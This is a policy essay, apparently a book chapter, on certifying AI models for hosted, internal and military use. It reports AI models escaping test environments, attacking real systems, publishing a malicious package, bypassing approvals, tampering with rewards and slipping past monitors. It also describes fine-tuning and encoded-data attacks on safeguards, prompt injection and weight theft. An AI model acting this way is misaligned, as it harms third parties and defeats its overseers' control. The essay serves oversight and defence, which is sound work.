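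Safeguards may block fewer requests because they have become more accurate or because the rules have been loosened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports about 55 percent fewer blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2 than with 5.1, while Anthropic describes the safeguards as equally robust. An earlier fall, between Fable 5 and 5.1, came partly from Anthropic's decision to let ordinary users search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. To distinguish the two causes, an agency would run the same private sets of harmful and harmless requests before and after each change.

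### One certificate or two

Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so testers should measure their raw abilities only once, using Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent. Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent because its safeguards interfered with some of the tasks, so testing only Fable would have underestimated the model.

But the two products depend on different protections. Fable's classifiers are supposed to make it safe for people Anthropic hasn't vetted, while Mythos relies much more on Anthropic choosing its users well. The agency could issue one certificate for the model and a separate deployment card for each way of offering it. It could then suspend general access after a jailbreak without taking the model away from people defending power stations or banks. The US government did something similar in June, when it let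 organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure regain access to Mythos 5 before it lifted the controls on Fable (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*).

Mythos 5.2 would need a third card because business customers can also use it through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities, even if they are outside the cybersecurity vetting programme. Claude Security restricts what customers can ask the model to do, so the agency should test whether they can get the model to do anything else.

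The shared certificate would still need capability limits set in advance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 does not reach the company's next tier of biological risk, but asks what result would have done so. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. Without a threshold set beforehand, a developer can always find a reason to accept the latest increase.

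### Who gets vetted access

Anthropic has separate access programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. A biologist in the life sciences programme gets more permissive biology safeguards but keeps all the others, so someone approved to design proteins does not also get help writing exploits. OpenAI has a comparable programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives people doing legitimate security work access to more of its models' abilities. Each company decides whom to admit, and an applicant rejected by one can apply to another, so an agency should set minimum checks on applicants that apply to every company.

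It should also limit how far a vetted group can grow without further review. According to cnBeta, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos from a selected group of defenders in April to hundreds of institutions in 15 countries by June 2026. There are good reasons to include more defenders, but each new organisation adds employees who could misuse the model and accounts that criminals could steal. After vetting an organisation, the developer should therefore still know which people use the model, require strong login protection and keep logs that the organisation cannot delete.

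### Customers who change the model or copy it

Customers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through an API. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on only ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. Customers can evade inspection of their training data by encoding the harmful examples. In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues taught GPT-4 a code and then trained it on encoded harmful examples. The altered model followed encoded harmful instructions 99 percent of the time, and filters on its inputs and outputs did not catch them.

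If testers can still get harmful help from a fine-tuned version of the model with every other safeguard running, the developer can restrict fine-tuning to vetted customers or not offer it, which is far easier than withdrawing the model.

Agents, which are models that can use tools, may also harm the customers who use them. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were less effective at blocking these attacks. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark, but that it can still sometimes bypass approvals and the classifiers that check its actions when it works without asking permission. Text filters alone therefore can't establish that an agent is safe. Testers need to check what the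 agent does with files, passwords and payments, and the surrounding software should block irreversible actions that the customer has not confirmed.

An API can also reveal information about the model behind it. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost less than $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy of a model, and distillation, in which someone trains another model on a hosted model's answers, is now a greater concern.

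Distillation can spread a hosted model's abilities to models without its safeguards, including open ones. Anthropic describes operations that use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers. Distillers had also extracted the model's reasoning by editing earlier parts of a conversation while keeping the record of that reasoning, so with Fable 5.1 Anthropic blocked new API accounts from doing this. A hosted approval should include a test of collection through many accounts, since account checks and rate limits are of little use if a thousand accounts can work together.

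### Requirements for a mass audience

Most of these safeguards concern people who set out to cause harm, but a public service also has to work acceptably for everyone else. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in one of every 10,000 conversations about self-harm. A service that hosts a million such conversations a week would give about 100 dangerous answers in that time. A company whose staff had two such conversations a week would see one about once a century. A failure rate that is tolerable for internal use could therefore be unacceptable for a public service.

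Bias also matters more at this scale. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 study in which Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models showed covert stereotypes about African Americans more negative than any that researchers had recorded in people. They compared models' responses to text in African American English and in standard American English. The models suggested less prestigious jobs for speakers of African American English, though they often described African Americans positively when asked directly. A bias requirement should therefore include pairs of requests that differ only in dialect, name or a similar clue, as well as direct questions.

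Results can also depend on which product people use. Anthropic found that Fable 5 handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its predecessors, and largely dealt with the problem by changing claude.ai's system prompt, the standing instructions that the app gives the model. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic similarly reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and that claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harm.

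A company that builds a companion app on the API writes its own instructions and may leave out the ones that improve the model's behavior in the developer's app. The agency should test the developer's app and the bare API separately. If only the app passes, the developer could require API customers who serve the public to include the missing instructions, or fix the problem through training.

### If the system changes every day

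A critic could say that certifying a hosted system is pointless because the developer can change it the next day. Fable's history supports this criticism. Anthropic launched it on 9 June, added a classifier on 1 July, and changed the safeguards again in August, September and November. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the August change, in which the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous content. In testing, biology requests went to the fallback model about 85 percent less often.

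Freezing a hosted system after certification would be worse than letting it change, because the developer could not fix new jailbreaks. The agency can instead certify limits that every version must meet, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers, and keep checking that each version meets them. These limits don't settle how large a change should require a new approval.

For example, the agency could send 1,000 harmful test requests a week to the live service from ordinary-looking accounts, and investigate if 20 or more get through. If the true failure rate is 1 percent, the agency would get a false alarm about once in 300 weeks. If the rate rises to 3 percent, it would have about a 98 percent chance of noticing in the first week. The agency would have to change the requests regularly so that the developer couldn't train its filters on them.

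Users should also be able to see when a safeguard intervenes. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 launched with a hidden restriction on using it to develop frontier language models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected 0.03 percent of traffic. After complaints, the company made it visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Hidden restrictions can make the system harder to probe, but they leave honest users with worse answers and no explanation. The agency could let developers keep the details of a filter secret but require them to tell users when it is triggered.

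### Illustrative requirements for M

M's developer could apply to certify M for general access and to certify a version for vetted security companies that has fewer cybersecurity safeguards. Both would have to meet the common core. The figures below are again illustrative.

| Subject | General access | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the safeguards | Outside experts spend 2,000 paid hours on the full system, including any fallback model. No single technique unlocks more than 5 of 100 private exploit-building tasks | Customers may build exploits for software they are authorised to test. In 500 hours, experts posing as customers get help against other targets in at most 5 of 100 tasks |
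| Biology | Experts get useful answers to at most 2 of 100 private questions about dangerous work | The same, because these customers have no need for biology |
| Harmless requests | The system blocks at most 1 percent of ordinary coding sessions and 5 percent of defensive security requests | The system blocks at most 1 percent of authorised security work |
| Detection | The agency runs 50 disguised misuse campaigns. The developer finds at least 45 within 24 hours | The developer finds at least 45 of 50 within one hour |
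| Repair | The developer contains a severe jailbreak within four hours and fixes it within three days | The same, and the developer can suspend one customer within 15 minutes without affecting others |
| Identity | The developer links accounts that share payment details or behaviour, and finds at least 90 percent of a planted network of 1,000 | The developer verifies each organisation and user, requires physical security keys and repeats the checks every year |
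| Fine-tuning | Versions that testers have tried to corrupt still pass the attack tests. Otherwise, the developer does not offer fine-tuning | Not available without a separate application |
| Agents | Hidden instructions cause a harmful action in at most 1 of 1,000 attempts. Payments and deletions need confirmation | The same, and the agent can reach only systems that the customer has registered |
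| Mass audience | Paired requests show no more than a 1-point difference in harmful or unfavourable answers between groups. Specialists find at most 1 dangerous reply in 10,000 test conversations about self-harm. The developer tests the app and the bare API | Not required, unless a customer uses M to serve the public or make decisions about people |

Even if the developer finds 45 of the 50 campaigns planted in the detection test, its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 79 percent, so the agency should keep planting new campaigns after approval.

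For general access, M might struggle most with harmless requests. Finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit it, so a classifier strict enough to stop attackers may block more than 5 percent of defensive work. M's developer could then send more defenders to the vetted version. But a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may not belong to an organisation that can apply, so the agency should also require a route for individuals.

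## Requirements for internal use

The developer's staff will use M long before customers do, often without the filters that customers face and while giving it access to the company's own code. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies may never release some of their best models, because a model that speeds up research can be worth more as a secret advantage than as a product.

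Salvador expected internal models to need fewer bias requirements, but *Certified Safe* ranks their secret use among the most serious enforcement problems. People outside the company are less exposed to an internal model's biases, but they are also unlikely to notice that the model exists.

### When internal use begins

The earliest possible trigger for approval is first inference, when a model first produces any output. This trigger would cover every use of a model, including during training. In reinforcement learning, a half-finished model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, so a ban on unapproved inference would stop developers from finishing their models.

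A later trigger is the first time staff use the model for their work. This moment is hard to identify, because an engineer who tries a new model on a real bug is both testing it and using it. It can also come too late, because a model can do harm during testing. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside organisations' systems during a test in January.

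The agency could also wait until the developer uses the model to build its successor. That is probably the most consequential internal use, but by then the model might have been handling the company's code and email for months.

An agency can use all three triggers and attach different requirements to each. Security and containment requirements would apply from the first inference. The developer would need approval before giving the model access to anything outside a sealed test environment. Such access is easier to check than whether an engineer was testing the model or using it for work. The developer would need further approval before using the model to build a successor.

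### Theft of the weights

Salvador would grade data centres by the strength of the attackers they can stop. He cites *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), in which Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND describe five security levels.

| Level | Attackers that the developer can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with a few days and about $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional with several weeks and about $10,000 |
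| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders: about ten experts with several months and $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies: about 100 people with a year and $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states: about 1,000 people with years and $1 billion |

Insiders are a particular concern in internal use because every employee who can run the model is already past the outer defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company must now also guard against its own models breaking out of its systems. From April 2026, the company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights, blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

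Limits on outgoing traffic slow theft because model files are large. If M's weights take up one terabyte, a thief could copy them in about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. At one megabit per second, copying them would take about three months, which gives the company much longer to notice.

### Models that left their test environments

The four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September all happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. In each exercise, a Claude model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

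Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a model attacked real systems during an evaluation. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, a public library of Python software. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems installed it, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

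Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had described their surroundings as simulated. Its later experiments weakened that explanation. When researchers edited the record of Mythos 5's run to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but continued to attack. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning and recklessness, although it found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt at concealment. Because a developer's first explanation of such an incident may be wrong, an agency should get the full records.

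Requiring a check, before every run, that the model's machine cannot reach the internet could have prevented all four incidents. Requiring only that test environments be "secure" would have achieved little, because neither Anthropic nor its partner knew about the open connection.

It would not have prevented two other incidents in 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a properly isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. OpenAI would have needed a second barrier to prevent its incident, and the institute would have needed clear limits on the task and a monitor that could stop the run.

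Anthropic now asks outside testers for most of this. Before a series of tests, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally from one isolated environment inside another. They should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because models given impossible tasks often look for ways around the rules. They should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no internet access may be false.

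An agency should also test the monitor, including with persuasive but false explanations. Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors, which reviews completed actions, on the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. Newer monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

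### Errors carried into the next model

Developers increasingly use AI to build AI. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" roughly means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, and Claude models investigated how staff did the work and rated how automated it was. The estimate is useful for tracking a trend within the company, but an agency should have people check a sample of the ratings.

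*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the non-profit METR interviewed Anthropic employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI itself caused much of the acceleration.

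A model that writes training tasks or grades another model's answers can pass on its faults. The developer may miss these faults if the same model also checks for them. The Decoder reports Anthropic's warning that rare cases of misalignment could become more frequent and less well understood over successive models.

Nobody has yet shown this happening over several generations, but there is evidence that flawed training tasks can cause serious misbehaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn rewards. The model learned to pursue high scores even through potentially harmful actions, including breaking out of simulated test environments and tampering with its own rewards. Anthropic's ordinary models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

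A developer may not be able to review everything by hand. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments in use. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic doesn't say that AI created these faults, but the same backlog could easily develop when AI produces the training material. An agency could require the developer to slow production whenever the amount of unreviewed material exceeds a fixed limit.

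### Power and the need for outside knowledge

Stix and colleagues also worry that a small group could gain power through a model that outsiders don't know about. If AI research made a company's models improve very quickly, the company could gain capabilities that governments had no time to prepare for. The people in control might use them for economic or political advantage. There is much less evidence for this threat than for theft or harmful actions. Testing the model alone could not rule it out, because a perfectly obedient model could make the problem worse.

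They make five proposals:

- Companies should extend their safety policies to internal use, and test models for scheming before staff use them.
- Rules should specify who may use each model and for what, with more restricted access to the most capable ones.
- One internal team should monitor use, and a separate board should oversee decisions about it.
- Companies should share test results and safety measures with selected staff and government agencies before internal use.
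- Companies and governments should prepare joint plans for emergencies.

These proposals are addressed to companies, so an agency would have to turn them into requirements it could test. It can check access rules by trying to log in with an unauthorised account. Judging an oversight board is harder, because the company can appoint people who never object. The agency could review the board's past decisions and require the board to report disagreements directly to the agency.

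Stix and colleagues compare internal AI with products that other industries must control before selling them. They focus mostly on pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, because these resemble AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. American laboratories must register before they hold the most dangerous pathogens, and the FBI screens staff who will have access. A company must normally notify the Environmental Protection Agency at least 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, though small quantities for research are exempt. Pesticide researchers can usually test on up to ten acres of land without a permit, but need one for larger trials.

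Rules for chemicals and pesticides use quantity as a rough measure of danger. An AI agency could similarly limit the number of copies running at once or the computing power they use, which would constrain automated research. But a single copy can be stolen or break into another company, so security and containment need the stricter approach that governments take to pathogens.

### Testing before approval

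If a company needed approval before running a model, it could not produce the evidence that approval requires. Aviation regulators solved this with the experimental certificate. The FAA issues it for research flights and for flights that show compliance with the certification basis. An aircraft flying under one must normally stay within an assigned test area until flights have shown that it is controllable, and it may not carry passengers or cargo for payment.

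An AI agency could issue an experimental permit along with the authorisation to train. The permit would allow only named staff to use the model, in sealed test environments and for a fixed period. The developer could not use the model's output in a product or to train a successor, just as an experimental aircraft cannot carry paying passengers.

The analogy with test flights is weaker on containment. A test flight mainly endangers the crew and people below, but the package that Mythos 5 published reached 15 systems in about an hour. Developers also remove safeguards during some tests to measure a model's full abilities. An experimental permit should therefore postpone performance requirements but keep every security and containment requirement.

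Sealed tests can't supply all the evidence, partly because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The permit could include a second stage in which, for example, 50 engineers use the model on real code for 30 days. A person would review each change before it took effect, and the model would have no access to payments, weights or training systems.

This answers the objection that approval would make testing impossible, but approval would still cause delay. When the best open model trails the best closed one by about three months, a 90-day decision could use up much of a company's lead. The agency should set itself a short deadline and let the supervised trial continue while it decides.

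### Finding secret use

A company that expects a large advantage from its model may be tempted to use it without approval. Salvador describes how the company could copy a model immediately after a supervised training run and give the copy to its engineers. It could also submit one model for testing and use another.

Salvador draws a warning from Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced emissions in laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Regulators learned the explanation in 2015 from an employee who defied his supervisors. Salvador therefore recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers, and notes that the US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded them more than $500 million in 2021. Whistleblowers are most useful when many people know about a violation, so a project known only to a few loyal executives could go unreported.

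Inspections don't depend on anyone coming forward, but inspectors need access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent confidential information from helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected its account. That arrangement is reasonable for a voluntary public report, but a certification agency should see everything and let the company redact only the published version. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces plans to embed outside evaluators with access comparable to its internal risk teams', which would be closer to what an inspector needs.

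Compute records reveal large-scale use better than small-scale use. Suppose M uses 200 billion parameters for each token, which takes about 400 billion operations. If 1,000 copies each produce 50 tokens a second, they need about 0.3 percent as much computation per second as a 90-day training run for M. A company could easily hide that among other work. But 100,000 copies would need about 26 percent of the training run's rate, which would stand out in a data centre's records. These figures assume that chips are as efficient at generating text as they are in training. They are usually less efficient, which would make secret use somewhat easier to spot.

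To catch a substituted model, inspectors can compare the digital fingerprint of the developer's weights file with the one on the certificate. A match doesn't prove that the servers are running that file, so inspectors should also send secret prompts to randomly chosen servers and compare the results with those from a certified copy. If 5 percent of servers ran another model, checking 60 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The developer could hide servers, so inspectors would also need to compare its list of servers with its purchases of chips and electricity.

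### What existing laws require

California's SB 53 directly addresses internal use. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risks from a developer storing, using or deploying a model, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that developers' published safety frameworks must cover internal use and the security of unreleased weights. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), notes that large developers must also send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

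None of this requires approval. The law requires a public report only before a developer makes a new frontier model available to third parties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). A model used only inside the company therefore needs no such report.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition of deployment that included a developer's own use of a model, except for training, developing or evaluating it. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

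The EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models apply once a developer places a model on the EU market. The Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before that point. Its preamble also says that a model used purely for internal processes should not count as on the market if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose internal model writes most of the code for its public chatbot might not qualify for this exception, but the Act doesn't define "essential".

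These laws might not cover M. Its training compute is below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. It exceeds the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but the EU's requirements for such models would not normally apply while M remained a research model. A certification law should therefore explicitly cover internal use and allow the agency to add capable models below the compute threshold.

### Illustrative requirements for M

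These requirements would supplement the common core. Each would continue to apply at later stages, and the numbers are again only examples.

| Applies from | Requirement | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| First inference | Attackers cannot take the weights | The site meets RAND's level 3. Ten experts with $1 million, six months and one employee's login fail to copy M |
| First inference | M stays inside its test environment | An automatic check before every run finds no route to the internet. Two independent barriers separate M from outside systems, and a live monitor stops at least 99 of 100 staged escape attempts |
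| Access to real company systems | M rarely takes harmful actions to finish a task | M attempts no serious harmful action in 3,000 long, realistic tasks, including some that it cannot complete within the rules |
| Access to real company systems | Monitors catch harmful actions | The agency plants 200 harmful actions, half with persuasive false explanations. The live monitor blocks at least 190 |
| Access to real company systems | Nobody can use M secretly | Every session has a named user and a log that the user cannot alter. Inspectors check 60 random servers each month |
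| Use in decisions about staff or applicants | M treats people fairly | M passes the same comparison of paired requests as for general hosted access |
| Building a successor | Reviewers can find faults in M's work | The agency plants 50 faults in training tasks and code written by M. Reviewers who do not rely on M find at least 45 |
| Building a successor | The government knows how fast capabilities are growing | The developer reports monthly on M's share of research work, the computing power it uses and the abilities of unreleased models |

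Even if M made no harmful attempts in the 3,000 tasks, its true rate could still be about one in 1,000. At that rate, copies of M doing 100,000 similar tasks a month would make about 100 harmful attempts, and a monitor that blocked 95 percent of them would still miss about five. The developer should also limit what M can reach, so that a missed action can damage a test database but not the company's only copy of its records.

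Containment might be the hardest requirement for M to meet. A model that finds flaws missed by experienced testers may also find one in the software that confines it, as OpenAI's models did. For the most dangerous tests, the developer should run M on machines with no physical connection to the internet or the rest of the company, and have people inspect the results before physically transferring them off those machines.

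## Requirements for military use

Armed forces generally certify their own aircraft without approval from civil aviation regulators, and they would probably want to certify their own AI models too. The organisation that wants to use a model would then also decide whether it is good enough.

### How armed forces certify aircraft

Armed forces usually build a certification basis by selecting from a large catalogue of criteria. The American catalogue is the handbook MIL-HDBK-516, *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (NPFC, 2014). It has 527 pages and is officially only guidance. Each service's airworthiness authority uses it to write the certification basis for a particular aircraft.

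The European counterpart, the *EMACC Handbook* (MAWA Forum, 2018), has rules for this selection, which engineers call tailoring. The authority decides which criteria apply and records its reasons for leaving any out. It may not delete a criterion that applies. For an expendable drone, for example, it can leave out criteria that protect a crew, but the designers still have to consider people and property nearby. The authority also adds measurable values where useful and writes new criteria for features the catalogue doesn't cover. The MAWA Forum, a group of European military airworthiness authorities, warns against using tailoring to relax the criteria and notes that military operations may require a more demanding list.

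The Italian Ministry of Defence (2025) has based its own rules on the European catalogue. These rules include separate requirements for loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then crash into it.

Military authorities can also approve an aircraft that does not meet every requirement. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) explains that if software has not completed all the required development and testing tasks, the US military can formally accept the remaining risk. A civil regulator would have to refuse certification in the same situation. Under Pentagon rules, a programme manager can accept a medium risk, but only the service's top acquisition official can accept a high one, and a representative of the users must agree.

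Letting an authority accept risks makes sense in war, when grounding an imperfect helicopter may lead to more deaths than flying it. It also makes a named person responsible for each decision. But civilians near a target have no representative who must agree to the risk, so an authority should be slower to accept risks to them than risks to its own troops.

### First attempts to certify military AI

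Britain's Military Aviation Authority (MAA) issued guidance in October 2025 on AI that can affect an aircraft's flight path, engines or safety. Under *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (Military Aviation Authority, 2025), applicants should agree with the MAA in advance how they will show that the AI is safe. The MAA recommends that early systems use models that stop learning before installation, with conventional software to keep the aircraft's behaviour within limits. It considers systems that adapt during use very hard to certify at present.

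The MAA accepts that nobody can test an AI system in every foreseeable condition, so designers should expect odd behaviour and limit its effects. Where AI replaces a person or older software, it may be enough to show that the AI performs at least as well, provided the old standard is still acceptable. This gives an authority a pass mark when nobody knows the ideal failure rate.

American naval aviation has a more concrete design. Costello and Adams describe a two-day meeting in June 2021 at which military engineers, regulators and manufacturers discussed a drone that refuels from a tanker without human supervision. When the drone is 5 to 20 feet behind the basket at the end of the tanker's fuel hose, a neural network locates the basket and guides the drone in. The group proposed a "corridor of autonomy", a fixed volume of air behind the tanker, and the drone may follow the network's directions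 only inside it. Conventional software checks the directions and takes over if they would carry the drone out of the corridor or too close to the tanker. Engineers can certify that software by existing methods, so they don't have to prove that the network is always right.

*Enhancing Safety in Military Aviation* (Delgado-Aguilera Jurado, Ortolá Plaza and colleagues, 2025) describes work in Spain towards a certification basis for an AI-based air combat system. It combines military and civil standards into a first draft, then compares the draft with an international overview of trustworthy AI. The draft did not cover updates to the model or misuse by people who rely on it too much. The paper offers a method for building the certification basis but does not yet provide a finished one.

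### Buying a general-purpose model

Conventional software can check whether a drone is inside its permitted area, but a general-purpose model has no comparable boundary to check. The software cannot determine whether a model's summary of 200 intelligence reports is correct, though it can check narrower things, such as whether each claim links to a report and how old that report is.

Armed forces will buy many of these models from companies, much as they buy airliners and convert them into tankers. The armed service remains responsible for approving the converted aircraft, and alterations the civil regulator has not approved may invalidate the civil certificate. Likewise, an army that fine-tuned M could reuse the evidence for the common core but would have to repeat every test that fine-tuning might affect.

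Some civilian requirements would not make sense for military use. The public version of M should refuse to help plan an attack, but planning attacks is part of a military planner's job. Unnecessary refusals can also be dangerous, for example if a medic asks how to treat exposure to a nerve agent. M should still refuse to help design biological weapons, because international law bans them and so no lawful military role requires that help.

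Other requirements become stricter, including resistance to deception. An ordinary test measures how often a model makes mistakes on typical material, while an enemy looks for the material that causes the most mistakes. Suppose M recognises 98 percent of vehicles in normal satellite images, but one camouflage pattern fools it 60 percent of the time. An enemy that discovers the pattern will paint it on every vehicle, raising M's failure rate from 2 percent to 60 percent. The authority should therefore base its pass mark on M's failure rate against the most successful deception testers can find, instead of its average failure rate.

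Records matter more in military use because, after a mistaken strike, investigators need to know which version of the model an analyst used, what input it received, what output it produced and who acted on that output. The developer can't see any of this on a classified network, so the armed forces have to do the monitoring that a developer does for its hosted customers, and they need staff who understand the model well enough to do it.

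The requirements on theft, hidden triggers and containment still apply. Theft would be worse than usual because the military version has fewer refusals for a thief to remove.

### American, British and European rules

The main American policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human input, so the requirement does not mean that a person approves every shot.

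In the United States, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems are exempt. At the second review, the officials check, among other things, that testers have tried the weapon against realistic enemy action, that trained operators can switch its functions off and that engineers can reprogram it quickly. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires new approval. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

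Much of this resembles a certification basis, but the directive sets no measurable standard for "appropriate". It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons, so it might not cover a general-purpose model that runs on an office computer and helps an analyst choose targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole kill chain, the process from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would close the gap, but officials would need to set a sensible limit, or every program an analyst uses could need a weapons review.

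President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Three months after the deadline, the January 2023 version still appears to be the latest public text. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a rapid revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing national-security AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standardised framework for assessing the models that the Pentagon uses. The testing methods and the framework could both supply the means of compliance that a certification basis needs.

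British policy is in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which includes five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. For aircraft, the Military Aviation Authority makes reliability testable. The applicant must set a performance target for the AI in its operating context and demonstrate that the AI meets it, with a level of confidence that matches the danger of failure.

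The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that companies supply, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same system to armies and hospitals, the Act still covers the civilian sales. It also covers a military system if a government later gives it to the police for ordinary law enforcement. Each EU country has to write its own requirements for purely military systems. International rules on autonomous weapons may not fill the gap soon. In *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, Le Poidevin (2026) reported that American and Russian opposition had put an agreement in doubt by September.

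### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic refused to let the US military use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* (The Next Web, 2026). The disagreement became public in February 2026. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which led to a ban on government use of its technology.

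Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, and that mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and held that the government and its commanders, not a supplier, should decide how it is used. The June memorandum requires the government to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially change it without approval.

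The courts have given each side some support. In March, a San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the designation in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the designation in the other lawsuit. At a May hearing there, two of the three judges questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth's decision (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in the California case that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. Fortune (2026) reported that the government was expected to fight the ruling.

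Certification could settle part of this dispute. An authority can test whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon, and it would not approve a model that failed for that role, whatever the contract allowed. Anthropic's limit is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after review, but a developer may know its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. Testing can't settle the argument about surveillance. A more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective, so legislators have to decide whether to allow it.

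The government also has a good case for preventing the developer from withdrawing a model, since people could die if the model became unavailable during an operation. But someone must be able to withdraw a faulty model, so the developer should have to report every serious defect it finds, and an authority outside the operating unit should have the power to ground the model, as it would an aircraft.

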